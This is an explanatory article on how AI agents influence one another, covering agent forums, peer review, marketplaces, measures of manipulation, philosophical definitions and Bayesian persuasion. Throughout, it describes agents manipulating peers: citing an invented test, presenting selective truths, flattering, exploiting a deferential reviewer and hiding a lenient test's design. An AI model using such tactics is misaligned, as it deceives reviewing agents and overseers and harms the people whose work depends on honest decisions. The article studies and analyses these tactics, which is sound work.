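# Honest Persuasion and Manipulation in AI Agents' Attempts to Gain Influence

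## Influence attempts between AI agents

An influence attempt is anything an agent does to change what another agent or a person believes, prefers or does. AI agents now have many opportunities to influence one another because more of them work in groups, where they review each other's code, negotiate for different people and post on the same forums. Some attempts use evidence and argument, while others rely on flattery, false claims, favours that call for a favour in return, or some agents' tendency to agree with whatever they read. AI safety researchers study these methods partly because agents in a group can persuade each other to make bad decisions, and partly because the way an agent persuades its peers may indicate its goals.

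### Agents and the places where they meet

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. An *agent* is a system that uses such a model to take actions toward a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only responds to prompts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an analysis of a social network for agents, uses the word in the same sense. The agent's software runs the model in a loop. The model receives the state of the task and writes an action, such as running a test or sending a message. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then continues. A message from another agent reaches the model as text, alongside the test results and the user's instructions.

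Whether one agent needs to influence another depends on their relationship. In Claude Code, a programming product from the AI company Anthropic, an agent can hand parts of its work to subagents, which are further copies of the model that work in parallel, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains. The main agent can simply instruct them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) contrasts this arrangement, in which one agent uses another much like a software tool, with interactions between long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Peers cannot give each other orders, so an agent that wants something from a peer has to win it over.

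Shared research forums are one place where AI agents try to influence each other. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Each copy had its own workspace, access to a server that scored its ideas, and a forum where it posted findings for the other eight. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran teams of five agents with a forum and a leaderboard. Each result came with a snapshot of its code so that the other four could extend the method instead of reinventing it. These forums are designed to let agents influence each other's work, and a post with a high score draws other agents toward its method even if the score is wrong.

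The same project also had agents review each other's work. Before any training run could start, another copy of the model read the code and approved or rejected it, and a further copy checked that the write-up matched the code. An agent awaiting such a decision has something to gain from influencing the reviewer. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds test scenarios on this pattern, in which one agent seeks approval for a data-handling proposal, a piece of code or a draft report, and another checks the submission against written rules.

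Agents also bargain on behalf of people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. A Claude agent then represented each employee in a Slack marketplace. The agents wrote the listings, haggled, and closed 186 deals for real goods, and no human stepped in after trading began. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel, in which agents pitched and traded books for staff in six offices. An agent in such a market acts for somebody, so some salesmanship is part of its job.

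The most public meeting place is Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site that opened in late January 2026 and admits only AI agents as members. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities and accumulate a reputation score. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents, though that figure doesn't show how many are active. The same agents also serve as personal assistants and coding tools, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), so what an agent picks up on the site could in principle carry over into its other work. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the posting is social in any meaningful sense or largely an "as-if performance". The same doubt applies to influence, since a comment praising another agent's post may have no aim and merely resemble the comments people leave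 on such sites.

### Why influence is often useful

Much of the influence between agents is the reason for putting several of them on a task. Suppose a coding agent overlooks a security hole, a reviewing agent points it out, and the coding agent rewrites the passage. The reviewer's influence attempt has succeeded, and everyone is better off. Debate systems, in which agents criticise each other's candidate answers, rely on the same process.

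*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes persuasion as an ability that helps agents correct false assumptions and reach better decisions, but warns that coordinated agents can also use it to spread manipulative narratives at scale. Smith and colleagues likewise call much influence between agents benign or even desirable, and suspect this will make persuasion harder to guard against than lies or threats. A developer can try to train a model never to lie, but a model that never changed another agent's mind would be useless as a reviewer.

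Experiments published in 2026 indicate that influence between agents is measurable and sometimes large. Smith and colleagues found that every model they tested as an influencer in their review scenarios moved reviewing agents from rejection to approval. In their replica of a shared research forum, some models turned a fellow agent's project in a direction they chose.

### Influencer, target, method and amount

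The *influencer* is the agent that makes an influence attempt, and the *target* is the agent or person it is trying to change. The words "in order to" in the definition of an attempt exclude accidental influence, which Smith and colleagues leave aside. For example, one agent's log file may lead another to drop an idea even though the agent that wrote the log had no such purpose. An observer has to infer a language model's purpose. Saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means that its actions keep tending toward that outcome as circumstances change, whether or not the agent experiences anything.

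The *method*, or tactic, is the means the influencer uses to try to bring about the change, such as evidence, praise, a false claim or a favour. The *amount of influence* is how far the targets' beliefs, votes or actions move compared with what would have happened without the influencer's attempt. Gausen makes the same comparison in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, where she defines a system as influencing people when it gets them to do, believe or feel something that they otherwise would not have. If a committee of agents was going to approve a plan anyway, an agent that argued for it gained no influence by doing so.

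Two further quantities describe a model's behaviour over many conversations. *Propensity* is how often the model uses a tactic under given conditions. *Efficacy* is how much a tactic, or a model, changes its targets. If an influencer praises its target before making a request in 30 of 200 conversations, its propensity for that tactic under those conditions is 15%. If targets grant the request in 60% of the conversations with praise and in 50% of otherwise identical conversations without it, the efficacy of the praise is 10 percentage points. A model can use a tactic often with little effect, or rarely with a large effect. For example, an agent might flatter in every message and persuade nobody, or lie once in a thousand messages and win the vote when it does.

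*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured both propensity and efficacy in nine studies with 10,101 people. Its design shows why propensity is defined "under given conditions". In both arms the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, but in one they told it to use specific manipulative cues and in the other they told it not to deceive. The second arm comes closer to measuring what a model does of its own accord, because the first measures how well it follows an instruction to manipulate. To measure efficacy, the researchers compared participants who interacted with the model to a control group that only read information cards.

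*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Chen and colleagues list ten "alignment failures", several of which bear on influence. They define deception as stating something the model privately knows to be false when under pressure, and sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. A benchmark can score these behaviours, but it is often uncertain whether they reflect misaligned aims, which nobody observes directly. An agent that posts a wrong figure because its test script had a bug has made a mistake. An agent that invents the figure because an experimenter told it to lie has shown that it can and will lie on request, but not that it would lie for an aim nobody gave it.

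### What an observer can record

Researchers can use a group of agents' logs to record each influence attempt, the method used and its effect. None of these is a substitute for the others, and Smith and colleagues end their paper by calling for work to disentangle "intent, attempt, and effect".

Recording an influence attempt requires evidence that the influencer acted in order to change the target. An instruction to influence is weak evidence of this, since some models refuse. Smith and colleagues therefore make two estimates. One covers only the runs in which the influencer tried the assigned form of influence and followed its instructions. The other covers every run in which the influencer was told to try, including refusals, so it reflects what happens when someone deploys an agent with such a prompt.

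Researchers commonly have an *LLM judge* label the method the influencer used. An LLM judge is a language model that labels or scores another model's output using written criteria. The label must be based on the influencer's messages rather than its prompt, because an agent told to persuade without fabricating anything may still fabricate.

The effect can be a vote or an approval, which is easy to count, or a change of view that the target never mentions. To catch unspoken changes, the experimenters behind *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* put the same seven-point question to every target after each round of a simulated social network. They did not simply take the answer. They read off the probability that the model gave to each of the seven options, p₁ to p₇, and computed a score between 0 (fully against the proposal) and 1 (fully for it):

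b = (0·p₁ + 1·p₂ + 2·p₃ + 3·p₄ + 4·p₅ + 5·p₆ + 6·p₇) / 6

A target divided evenly between the fourth and fifth options scores 3.5/6, or about 0.58, and a later score of 0.70 would show movement even if the target's posts had not changed. The paper acknowledges that an agent's answers to such questions can shift with wording and context, so the score tracks movement on one fixed question and may not capture a belief in any deeper sense. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tests whether persuasion on one subject alters how an agent later carries out an unrelated task.

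### One vote, five methods

An example shows how the attempt and the effect can stay the same while the method changes. Five agents, A to E, are building an online shop and must choose between two database designs. Design X keeps everything about a customer in one large record, which is quick to read. Design Y spreads the same information over several linked tables, which are easier to keep consistent. The majority decides. Agent A wants design X, so it needs two votes besides its own, and it could go about getting them in any of these ways:

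- (a) A posts its benchmark results, meaning the timings of both designs on the same test queries, and includes the cases where X loses.
- (b) A praises B's judgement and then asks for B's vote.
- (c) A cites a test in X's favour that nobody ever ran.
- (d) A asks D, which has a record of deferring to other agents, to endorse X first, so that the others see a majority forming.
- (e) A reminds C that it backed C's caching plan, a scheme for keeping frequently used data close at hand.

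If X won by three votes to two whatever A chose, an observer who recorded only the outcomes would write the same entry five times.

The methods also differ in how easy they are to detect. Any of the agents can rerun the benchmark in (a), but the message in (c) may look identical to the one in (a) until someone looks for the test's log. If A writes to D privately, the rest of the group sees only D's endorsement and may take it for D's independent view. The messages in (b) and (e) need not contain any false statements. The example does not specify which design is better. The message in (c) would lead the group to the right choice on false grounds if X is better, and A could be completely candid and still win the vote for the worse design if Y is.

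Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or degrades the target's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Few people would object to (a) or defend (c). But (b), (d) and (e) are common in human offices, and whether they are objectionable seems to depend on details that the descriptions leave out.

A's choice of method may be better evidence about A than the number of votes it wins, because the vote count also depends on the merits of X, D's habit of giving way and what the others already believed. But A's operator may have prescribed the method, or A may have learned it from the human text its model was trained on, so concluding from the method that A is misaligned would require further evidence.

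## What makes an influence attempt manipulative

Philosophers largely agree on the clear cases of manipulation but disagree about what those cases have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, major revision March 2026) separates the question of which forms of influence are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Labeling an agent's message "manipulative" therefore doesn't settle whether it is wrong, because manipulation can be acceptable. Misdirection is a normal part of many sports, and an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing the location of a bomb may be doing the right thing.

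Most definitions describe manipulation as bypassing the target's reason, tricking them or pressuring them. Two others, which define it as hidden influence and as careless influence, matter for AI agents because an observer has to check different things to apply each one.

### Persuasion, coercion and nudges

Rational persuasion gives the target reasons, while coercion changes the target's options. Suppose that agent A, which wants its group to choose database design X, tells B that it will block all of B's code until B votes for X. B now has a reason to vote for X and can see it clearly. Klenk points out in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that coercers depend on this, because a threat that gave its victim no reason to comply wouldn't work. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches a decision without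 interfering with the person's options.

Manipulation and coercion differ by degree. Kligman and Culver, discussed in the same survey, reserve "coercion" for incentives so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist them. A's threat to block all of B's work might qualify, but a hint that A will be less helpful in future probably wouldn't.

A *nudge*, a term from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, is a subtle, non-coercive change in how a choice is presented, meant to get people to choose better. For example, there is some evidence that patients choose an operation more often when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. Agent A could do something similar by putting the queries on which X is fastest at the top of its benchmark table. A nudge that makes information easier to read seems harmless, but one that exploits a bias may be manipulative.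 Some defenders of nudges argue that a surgeon has to state the odds in one form or another, so choosing the form deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a passenger on a packed subway train, who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, A has to put its table in some order, but it could choose that order for a bad reason.

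### Influence that bypasses or subverts reason

The rough definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or degrades the target's reasoning. Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) describes a view close to this as the dominant one among philosophers, makes it precise, and then argues against it. He defines a person's rational capacities as the abilities to revise beliefs by the rules of logic, weigh options against one's own beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values in the light of new information, and act on the resulting judgement. An influence bypasses these capacities if it doesn't engage them at all.

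This account works best for extreme cases, such as a dean who hires psychologists to brainwash an academic into working harder. Subliminal advertising would be another example if it worked as well as people imagine. But everyday manipulation rarely bypasses the target's deliberation completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten ordinary tactics, including guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration, and none of them does so.

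Gorin's main counterexample is a politician, Jones, who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones is very sceptical about the existence of God and the truth of Scripture, but he regularly quotes Scripture in public so that these voters will think he is like them. If the quotations win him votes, he has plausibly manipulated the voters. But he hasn't bypassed their reasoning, because his plan depends on it. The voters have to recognise the references, infer that Jones shares their faith, and conclude from their own values that this is a reason to vote for him.

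A defender of the dominant view can reply that Jones *subverted* the voters' reasoning, because they would have been less likely to vote for him if they had known more. Gorin considers this the natural reply and tests three versions of it.

- On the narrowest version, to subvert someone's reason is to cause a state of mind that interferes with it, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law. But suppose a doctor wants a patient to turn down a treatment and truthfully says that 10% of patients die, knowing that "90% survive" would have had the opposite effect. The doctor exploits a bias the patient already had and doesn't interfere with anything.
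- A broader version says that subversion prevents a person's reason from serving the person's own ends. This covers the doctor, but it doesn't cover James, who will inherit money from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes that life without God would not be worth living. James presents him with the strongest arguments for atheism, hoping that Jacques will accept them and kill himself, which he does. Given Jacques's other beliefs, nothing has gone wrong with his reasoning.
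- The broadest version says that subversion steers people away from what they really have good reason to do. Gorin's counterexample is someone who plans to tell an enormous lie in two months' time and prepares by giving the target nothing but sound advice and true information. The liar then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. The target had good reason to trust the advice, and in Gorin's view the liar was manipulating the target throughout.

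Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. That conclusion rests heavily on the last example, and one could object that the liar planned to manipulate someone but ended up only giving good advice. The example matters for AI agents either way, because if an agent posted reliable results for weeks in order to exploit its reputation later, every message in its log from those weeks would be honest.

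### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend an influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them as saying that such influence works on people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of. On this account, people can be manipulated even while they are reasoning, as long as the influence escapes their attention. The account handles framing effects, misdirection and deception well.

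The standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden are nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are easy to notice. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's *intention* has to be hidden, as when Iago pretends to be Othello's friend. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. According to Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Susser and colleagues instead class overt influence as either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. This makes the definition consistent, but it means that a guilt trip has to count as a kind of persuasion or a kind of threat.

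Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a good proxy for manipulation on average, but they note that it fails for guilt trips. When several agents are involved, covertness also depends on whom the influence is hidden from. If agent A privately asks agent D to endorse X first, the request is hidden from the rest of the group but not from D.

### Trickery

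Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator can operate. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those that are relevant to the situation. Desires should fit what people believe they have reason to do. Emotions should be appropriate and should draw attention to what is important. On this account, an influencer acts manipulatively by trying to move someone's levers away from the settings that *the influencer* regards as ideal for that person. Noggle also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, so that survey comes from someone with a position in the debate.

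The account covers a wide range of cases. Iago makes Othello believe something false and feel a jealousy that the facts don't warrant. Someone who sulks to get his choice of restaurant when he knows it is his friend's turn to choose is trying to give his preference more weight than he thinks it deserves.

Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own standards for two reasons. First, lying works the same way, since people lie when they assert what they disbelieve, even if it turns out to be true. Second, influencers can at least know their own standards, so they can tell whether they are breaking a rule against manipulation. By these standards, no method is manipulative in itself. A speaker who describes starving children in vivid detail is using moral persuasion if she thinks the children's suffering deserves that much attention, and otherwise is playing on her listeners' emotions.

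Werner objects to how Noggle's account treats people whose standards are badly wrong. Noggle had already accepted that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear doesn't manipulate anyone, though people can condemn him for his racism. Werner imagines a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly. The principal sincerely believes that being frightened and confused is the ideal state for her, so on Noggle's account he doesn't manipulate her. Werner also imagines Egon, who believes that the ideal state for everyone else is whatever serves Egon. On the same account, Egon can deceive people without manipulating them. But if in a moment of weakness he treats someone honestly and kindly, he leads that person away from what he considers ideal, so the account classifies his honesty as manipulation.

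Werner reports that Noggle's 2018 reply was to keep the influencer's standards for deciding whether an individual is guilty of manipulation and to use objective standards for public policy questions, such as whether doctors should use nudges. Werner objects that this leaves two concepts with no systematic link between them and leaves observers unable to tell when an individual is manipulating someone. He adds that even the influencer gets too little guidance. If she asks what she would want in the other person's place, she ignores how that person differs from her, and if she adopts all of that person's values, the standards are no longer hers.

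Klenk argues instead that the account misses common kinds of manipulation. In one of his cases, a terrible cook threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats the lunch he made. In another, a politician who cares nothing about the environment wins votes by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. In a third, the manager of a school cafeteria puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. In Klenk's view, none of these influencers wants their targets to violate a norm of belief, desire or emotion. The politician's voters accept good arguments for a true conclusion, and the manager wants the pupils to eat the healthy food, whatever their reasons.

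A defender could add norms for the influencer, such as a rule against faking one's motives. Klenk replies that these norms explain the cases by themselves, so the original norms for the target become unnecessary.

### Pressure

The pressure account best handles cases like Mark's threat. On this view, the influencer penalizes refusal or makes it awkward, but not severely enough for the influence to count as coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one of the earliest versions to Faden, Beauchamp and King. They describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course and could refuse, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

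A lie can manipulate someone without putting any pressure on them, so most of the philosophers in this tradition claim only that non-coercive pressure is one way to manipulate people. Manipulation is then defined as either trickery or pressure, with no explanation of why one word covers both. Noggle's Mistake Account of 2025 tries to explain this. Trickery induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, so both work by inducing a mistake. It's doubtful that this covers every case. If Carola gives in to pressure because she correctly judges that eating a bad lunch is better than risking an injury to Mark, she hasn't made a mistake. Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, gave up on strict definitions and proposed that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest examples.

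### Careless influence

Klenk thinks that the other accounts go wrong by looking for something the manipulator intends. On his account manipulators fail to do something. They want an effect, and they don't care whether their method reveals reasons to the target. A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to act on good reasons *because* the target recognises them. It can be a picture or a display of emotion as well as an argument. Klenk states the requirement as two conditionals, and an influencer manipulates by violating either of them:

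1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
2. If the influencer had chosen a given method, that method would have revealed reasons to the target.

The politician with the good environmental arguments violates the first conditional. He gave good reasons because he believed, from polls or instinct, that they would work, and he would have used fear if it had worked better. The cafeteria manager violates the conditional too. Persuaders, by contrast, want people to change their minds on the basis of reasons, and would look for another method if theirs turned out to work some other way.

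The account also allows for unintentional manipulation. People who sulk or charm their way to what they want often don't intend to lead anyone astray, and Klenk compares them to people who talk without caring whether what they say is true.

Klenk leaves open exactly what "revealing reasons" means, and it isn't clear that the second conditional achieves its purpose. He introduces it because it should be possible to manipulate even a listener like *Star Trek*'s Mr Spock, who can be influenced only through written proofs. But every proof reveals reasons, so an influencer who sends Spock nothing but proofs seems to satisfy both conditionals whatever the motive.

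Klenk's definition may also be too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites dressing up for a job interview as a problem for any definition that treats all non-rational influence as manipulation. Most people who do this choose the suit because it works, so Klenk's definition seems to count them as manipulators too. He responds to such cases by saying that manipulation is often harmless, as between lovers or when parents manage small children, and that it is wrong only where the context calls for persuasion.

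### The database vote under the five accounts

The table applies each definition to the five messages agent A could send to win votes for design X. Where the verdict depends on something the example doesn't specify, the cell gives the condition.

| Manipulation is... | (a) Full results | (b) Praise | (c) Invented test | (d) Asking D to go first | (e) Reminder of past support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
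| bypassing or subverting reason | No | If the praise moves B whatever the merits of X | Yes, by subverting it | Yes, if D would defer regardless of the evidence | Only if a past favour is no reason for C |
| hidden influence | No | If B doesn't see what the praise is for | Yes | If A writes to D privately | No |
| trickery | No | If A thinks the praise false or irrelevant | Yes | If A thinks D's endorsement deserves little weight | If A thinks the favour shouldn't count |
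| pressure | No | Slightly, if it makes refusing awkward | No | Yes, on agents reluctant to oppose a majority | If C expects to lose A's support by refusing |
| carelessness | If A would have sent anything that worked | If A chose praise only because it works | Yes | If A only wanted the appearance of agreement | If A chose the reminder only because it works |

The invented test is not manipulative under the pressure account alone, and even that account's supporters would call it manipulative on other grounds. The accounts disagree most about the reminder in (e). It is completely open, so it is not manipulative under the hidden-influence account, but it may be the clearest case of pressure among the five.

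Only the carelessness account and Gorin's view, that good reasons can serve a manipulative plan, could condemn the full benchmark results. The definitions Gorin criticises could not. Whether this counts for or against the carelessness account depends on what the label "manipulative" is for. A group deciding whether to rely on (a) needs to check the timings, which A's motive doesn't affect. The motive is more useful for deciding whether to trust A's next message.

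### What an observer would have to know

The accounts also differ in the evidence they require. To apply the bypassing account, an observer has to find out whether the target's vote responded to the merits of the designs. The hidden-influence account requires knowing what the target noticed and what it could easily have noticed, and the pressure account requires knowing what the target expected to lose by refusing. None of them requires much knowledge of the influencer's mind, except that some versions of the hidden-influence account require a hidden purpose.

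Trickery is much harder to establish. In Noggle's example, Smith makes Jones angry. To decide whether Smith manipulated Jones, one has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle thinks this is so hard in practice that he recommends encouraging people to examine their own intentions instead of blaming or punishing others.

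This advice doesn't transfer well to a language model. When a user asks a model about its motives, it generates the answer the same way as any other text, and the answer may not describe what led to the earlier message. Researchers can sometimes read the reasoning a model wrote before it acted. If A had written "D always agrees, so get D to go first", that would be good evidence of a plan, but the absence of such a line would show little.

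Philosophers and lawyers also disagree about whether a machine can have the intentions that manipulation is supposed to require. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish the general requirement that manipulators be able to form intentions at all from the specific requirement that they have an intention with a particular content, as in Noggle's account. If technology can't meet the general requirement, it can only be a tool people use to manipulate each other. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses the possibility that an AI system takes its intention from its designer, which becomes more complicated when the system acts autonomously. It also discusses asking instead whether the harm was foreseeable, as negligence law does.

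In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) treat incentive, intent, covertness and harm as four separate axes of manipulation instead of using a single yes-or-no test.

- *Incentive* concerns whether a system does better at its objective by changing people. A recommender system may gain by making its users more predictable, and a chatbot whose training rewards approval may gain by winning approval in any way that works.
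- *Intent* is a matter of how the system behaves. A system intends an effect if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This separates planned influence from side effects.
- *Covertness* is the extent to which the target is unaware of the influence.
- *Harm* is a separate axis because manipulation can leave its target better off, as a paternalistic nudge is meant to do.

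Their own definition, which combines three of the axes, calls a system manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a human or another agent, and does so intentionally and covertly. This definition has the same difficulty with guilt trips, but the difficulty is easier to see when the axes are kept separate. If A sends the invented test and X happens to be the better design, the message scores high on intent and covertness and perhaps low on harm. An observer can record these scores without first deciding which philosopher's account of manipulation is right.

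### Agents trained on agreement

Suppose that developers train an agent only on whether other agents end up agreeing with it. Each time the others agree, the training makes the messages that preceded their agreement more likely, whether those messages contained a benchmark result or a compliment. The agent will use evidence or flattery depending on which works, and it never needs to believe that it is misleading anyone. Noggle's account would be hard to apply to this agent, because it may have no standards for its targets to fall short of. The carelessness account describes it well, since the training selected its methods for their effects and ignored whether they revealed reasons.

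Klenk suggests that his definition lends itself to causal modelling, because it concerns what the influencer would have done otherwise. This is easier to test with a language model than with a person, because researchers could place copies of A in the same discussion many times and change the benchmark results in some runs so that X loses on most queries. If A then posted the unfavourable results or switched to design Y, its use of evidence would seem to depend on what the evidence showed. If A readily switched from benchmarks to praise and favours, it was probably using the benchmarks because they persuaded people.

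Such a test needs no access to hidden intentions, but somebody still has to judge which messages reveal reasons. A might also behave differently in a replica than in real work. Klenk's conditionals are about an influencer's choice, and it is unclear how far A chose its method, since training had largely determined it before the conversation began. Real models also learn from other signals, including a great deal of human text and often some training in honesty, so few would fit the description exactly.

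### When the target is a language model too

It is unclear what it would mean to bypass a language model's reasoning. Gorin defines rational capacities by what they do, so a model can have them to the extent that it revises its claims in response to contrary evidence and acts on its conclusions. But everything another agent sends it arrives as text, and the same computation processes all of it. One can imagine a subliminal message reaching a person's brain by a route outside conscious thought, but a model has no such separate route. In the strict sense, then, it seems that nothing bypasses a model's reasoning, or that everything does if models don't reason at all. The closest equivalent to a subliminal message would be a string of characters that changed the model's vote without stating anything.

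A commenter on *reward hacking from a causal perspective*, an essay by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, considered formally describing manipulation as influence that bypasses a boundary around the target. But the commenter worried that it is hard to define the boundary so that covert information passing through a person's eyes and ears counts as going around it, while ordinary information counts as going through it. This problem is at least as serious for a model that receives only text, because all information reaches it through a single channel.

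Subversion is easier to apply because it concerns whether the reasoning works as it should. An experimenter can keep the evidence about X and Y constant and add praise to see whether B's vote changes, then keep the wording constant and change the evidence. If praise changes B's vote and evidence doesn't, the influence bypasses whatever ability B has to weigh the designs.

The experimenter still needs a standard for what B *should* respond to. Deferring to A is reasonable if A has usually been right, but it is a fault if D would defer to anyone. D's deference may also come from its training, in which case A resembles the doctor in Gorin's example, who exploits an existing bias. Models can also respond to the order and phrasing of a message. A has to use some order and phrasing, but as with nudges, that doesn't excuse A for exploiting their effects.

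Whether manipulating a model wrongs it is a separate question. Klenk thinks that manipulation becomes less acceptable the more the target is an agent in its own right, which is why adults owe reasons to older children more than to toddlers. It's unclear where a language model falls on that scale. But the agents in the database example are building a shop for somebody, and if A gets the worse design approved by exploiting D's habit of agreeing, that harms the shop's owner.

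## Evidence, selective truth and false claims

The targets of an influence attempt can examine what the influencer asserts, even if they cannot learn its motives. In the database vote, agent A wants its group to choose design X over design Y, and it could post anything from a complete set of timings to results from a test that nobody ran. Several kinds of statement fall between these two, and A can make most of them without lying.

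The list below runs from the most honest to the least, according to how A's assertions relate to what A knows.

- *Full and relevant evidence.* A asserts what it has good grounds to believe and includes whatever it knows that could change the decision. It posts the timings for all 20 test queries, including the seven on which X loses, together with the script that produced them.
- *Selective truth*, also called paltering. Every statement is true, but A chooses the statements so that the whole misleads. It posts the 13 queries on which X wins and doesn't mention the others.
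- *Claims the speaker cannot know.* A states something as fact without having any evidence about it. It writes that the shop's customers will hardly ever change their addresses, so X's slowness with updates won't matter, although it knows nothing about the customers.
- *Careless falsehood.* A says something false that it could have checked and didn't. It writes that X passed the consistency test without opening the log, which records a failure.
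- *Knowing falsehood.* A asserts what it takes to be false. It cites a test in X's favour, knowing that nobody ran one.

This ranking is by honesty, and the damage need not follow the same order. Thirteen true timings may win the vote for a bad design, while the guess about customers may turn out to be right. Whether a false claim counts as careless also depends on how much checking the group could expect. If A checked a figure with reasonable care and still got it wrong, it made an honest mistake.

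Selective truth and unknowable claims are easy to miss. When Smith and colleagues scored false claims in their review scenarios, they counted only statements that the scenario's documents contradict, so omissions didn't count. In their code-review scenario, influencers won some approvals without a counted false claim. Most of these rested partly on claims about the software's deployment that the influencer had no way of knowing were true, such as which traffic gets through a load balancer (the component that spreads requests over several servers). The reviewing agent then repeated these claims as fact, so anyone reading the log later would see two agents appear to agree on something that neither had checked.

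### Steering a perfect reasoner with true reports

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that selecting evidence can sway even a target that reasons perfectly, knows how the speaker gathered the evidence and hears only true reports. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the outcome to a judge. The numbers in that example also fit the database vote.

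Agent B will accept X if it thinks X is at least 50% likely to be good for the shop. Before any test, B puts the chance at 30%. Agent A wants B to accept X whether or not X is good. With no test, B rejects X. If A ran a perfectly accurate test, B would accept X 30% of the time. A does better with a lenient test, which always favours X when X is good and also favours it 3 times in 7 when X is bad. A announces this design, commits to it, runs the test and reports the result truthfully.

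P(favourable report) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(X is good, given a favourable report) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A favourable report raises B's estimate that X is good to exactly 50%, and B accepts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent target does what the speaker prefers. If B needed slightly more than 50%, a slightly stricter test would work.) An unfavourable report proves that X is bad, because a good X never produces one, and B then rejects X, as it would have without a test. The test can therefore only help A. B accepts X 60% of the time, even though it knows that X is good only 30% of the time.

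A more lenient test than this wouldn't persuade B. If a bad X passed half the time, a favourable report would raise B's estimate only to 0.3/0.65, or 46%, and B would reject X every time. A rational target's beliefs after a test must average out to its belief beforehand, and under A's test they do, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only limit on the beliefs a speaker can produce in a rational target by designing a test. They also showed that a speaker can generally gain if some news would help its case and the target isn't already indifferent between two options.

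The test does not help B. Without it, B always rejects X and is right 70% of the time. With it, B correctly accepts a good X in 30% of all cases and correctly rejects a bad X in 40%, so it is still right 70% of the time.

Whether A has manipulated B depends on the definition. A hasn't bypassed B's reason or tricked it, because B reasons correctly, A hides nothing, and 50% is the correct estimate. On Klenk's carelessness account, A does manipulate B, because A chose the test for its effect on the vote and would have chosen a less informative one if that had worked better. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the speaker as choosing information "with the intent of manipulating" the target's action "for his own benefit". Still, the open test looks more like hard advocacy than manipulation, since B knows that the test was lenient and could ask for a stricter one or run its own. The model leaves out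 both options, and A's advantage depends heavily on B not having them.

### When the target cannot see the test

If A conceals how lenient the benchmark is and reports only that it favours X, a trusting B might assume an ordinary benchmark that a bad design passes one time in ten. B's estimate of the probability that X is good would then rise to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.07), or 81%, when the correct figure for the lenient test is 50%. A would also have no reason to keep a bad design's pass rate down to 3 in 7. It could use a test that X always passes, and B would accept X every time.

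If B can't see which test A ran, a suspicious B would assume that A chose one X always passes. B would then learn nothing from a favourable report and would keep rejecting X, even if A had run a strict test. An honest A therefore has a reason to publish the test's design.

| Arrangement | B accepts X | B decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | 70% |
| Open test that never errs | 30% | 100% |
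| Open lenient test | 60% | 70% |
| Hidden test that X always passes, trusting B | 100% | 30% |
| Hidden test that X always passes, suspicious B | 0% | 70% |

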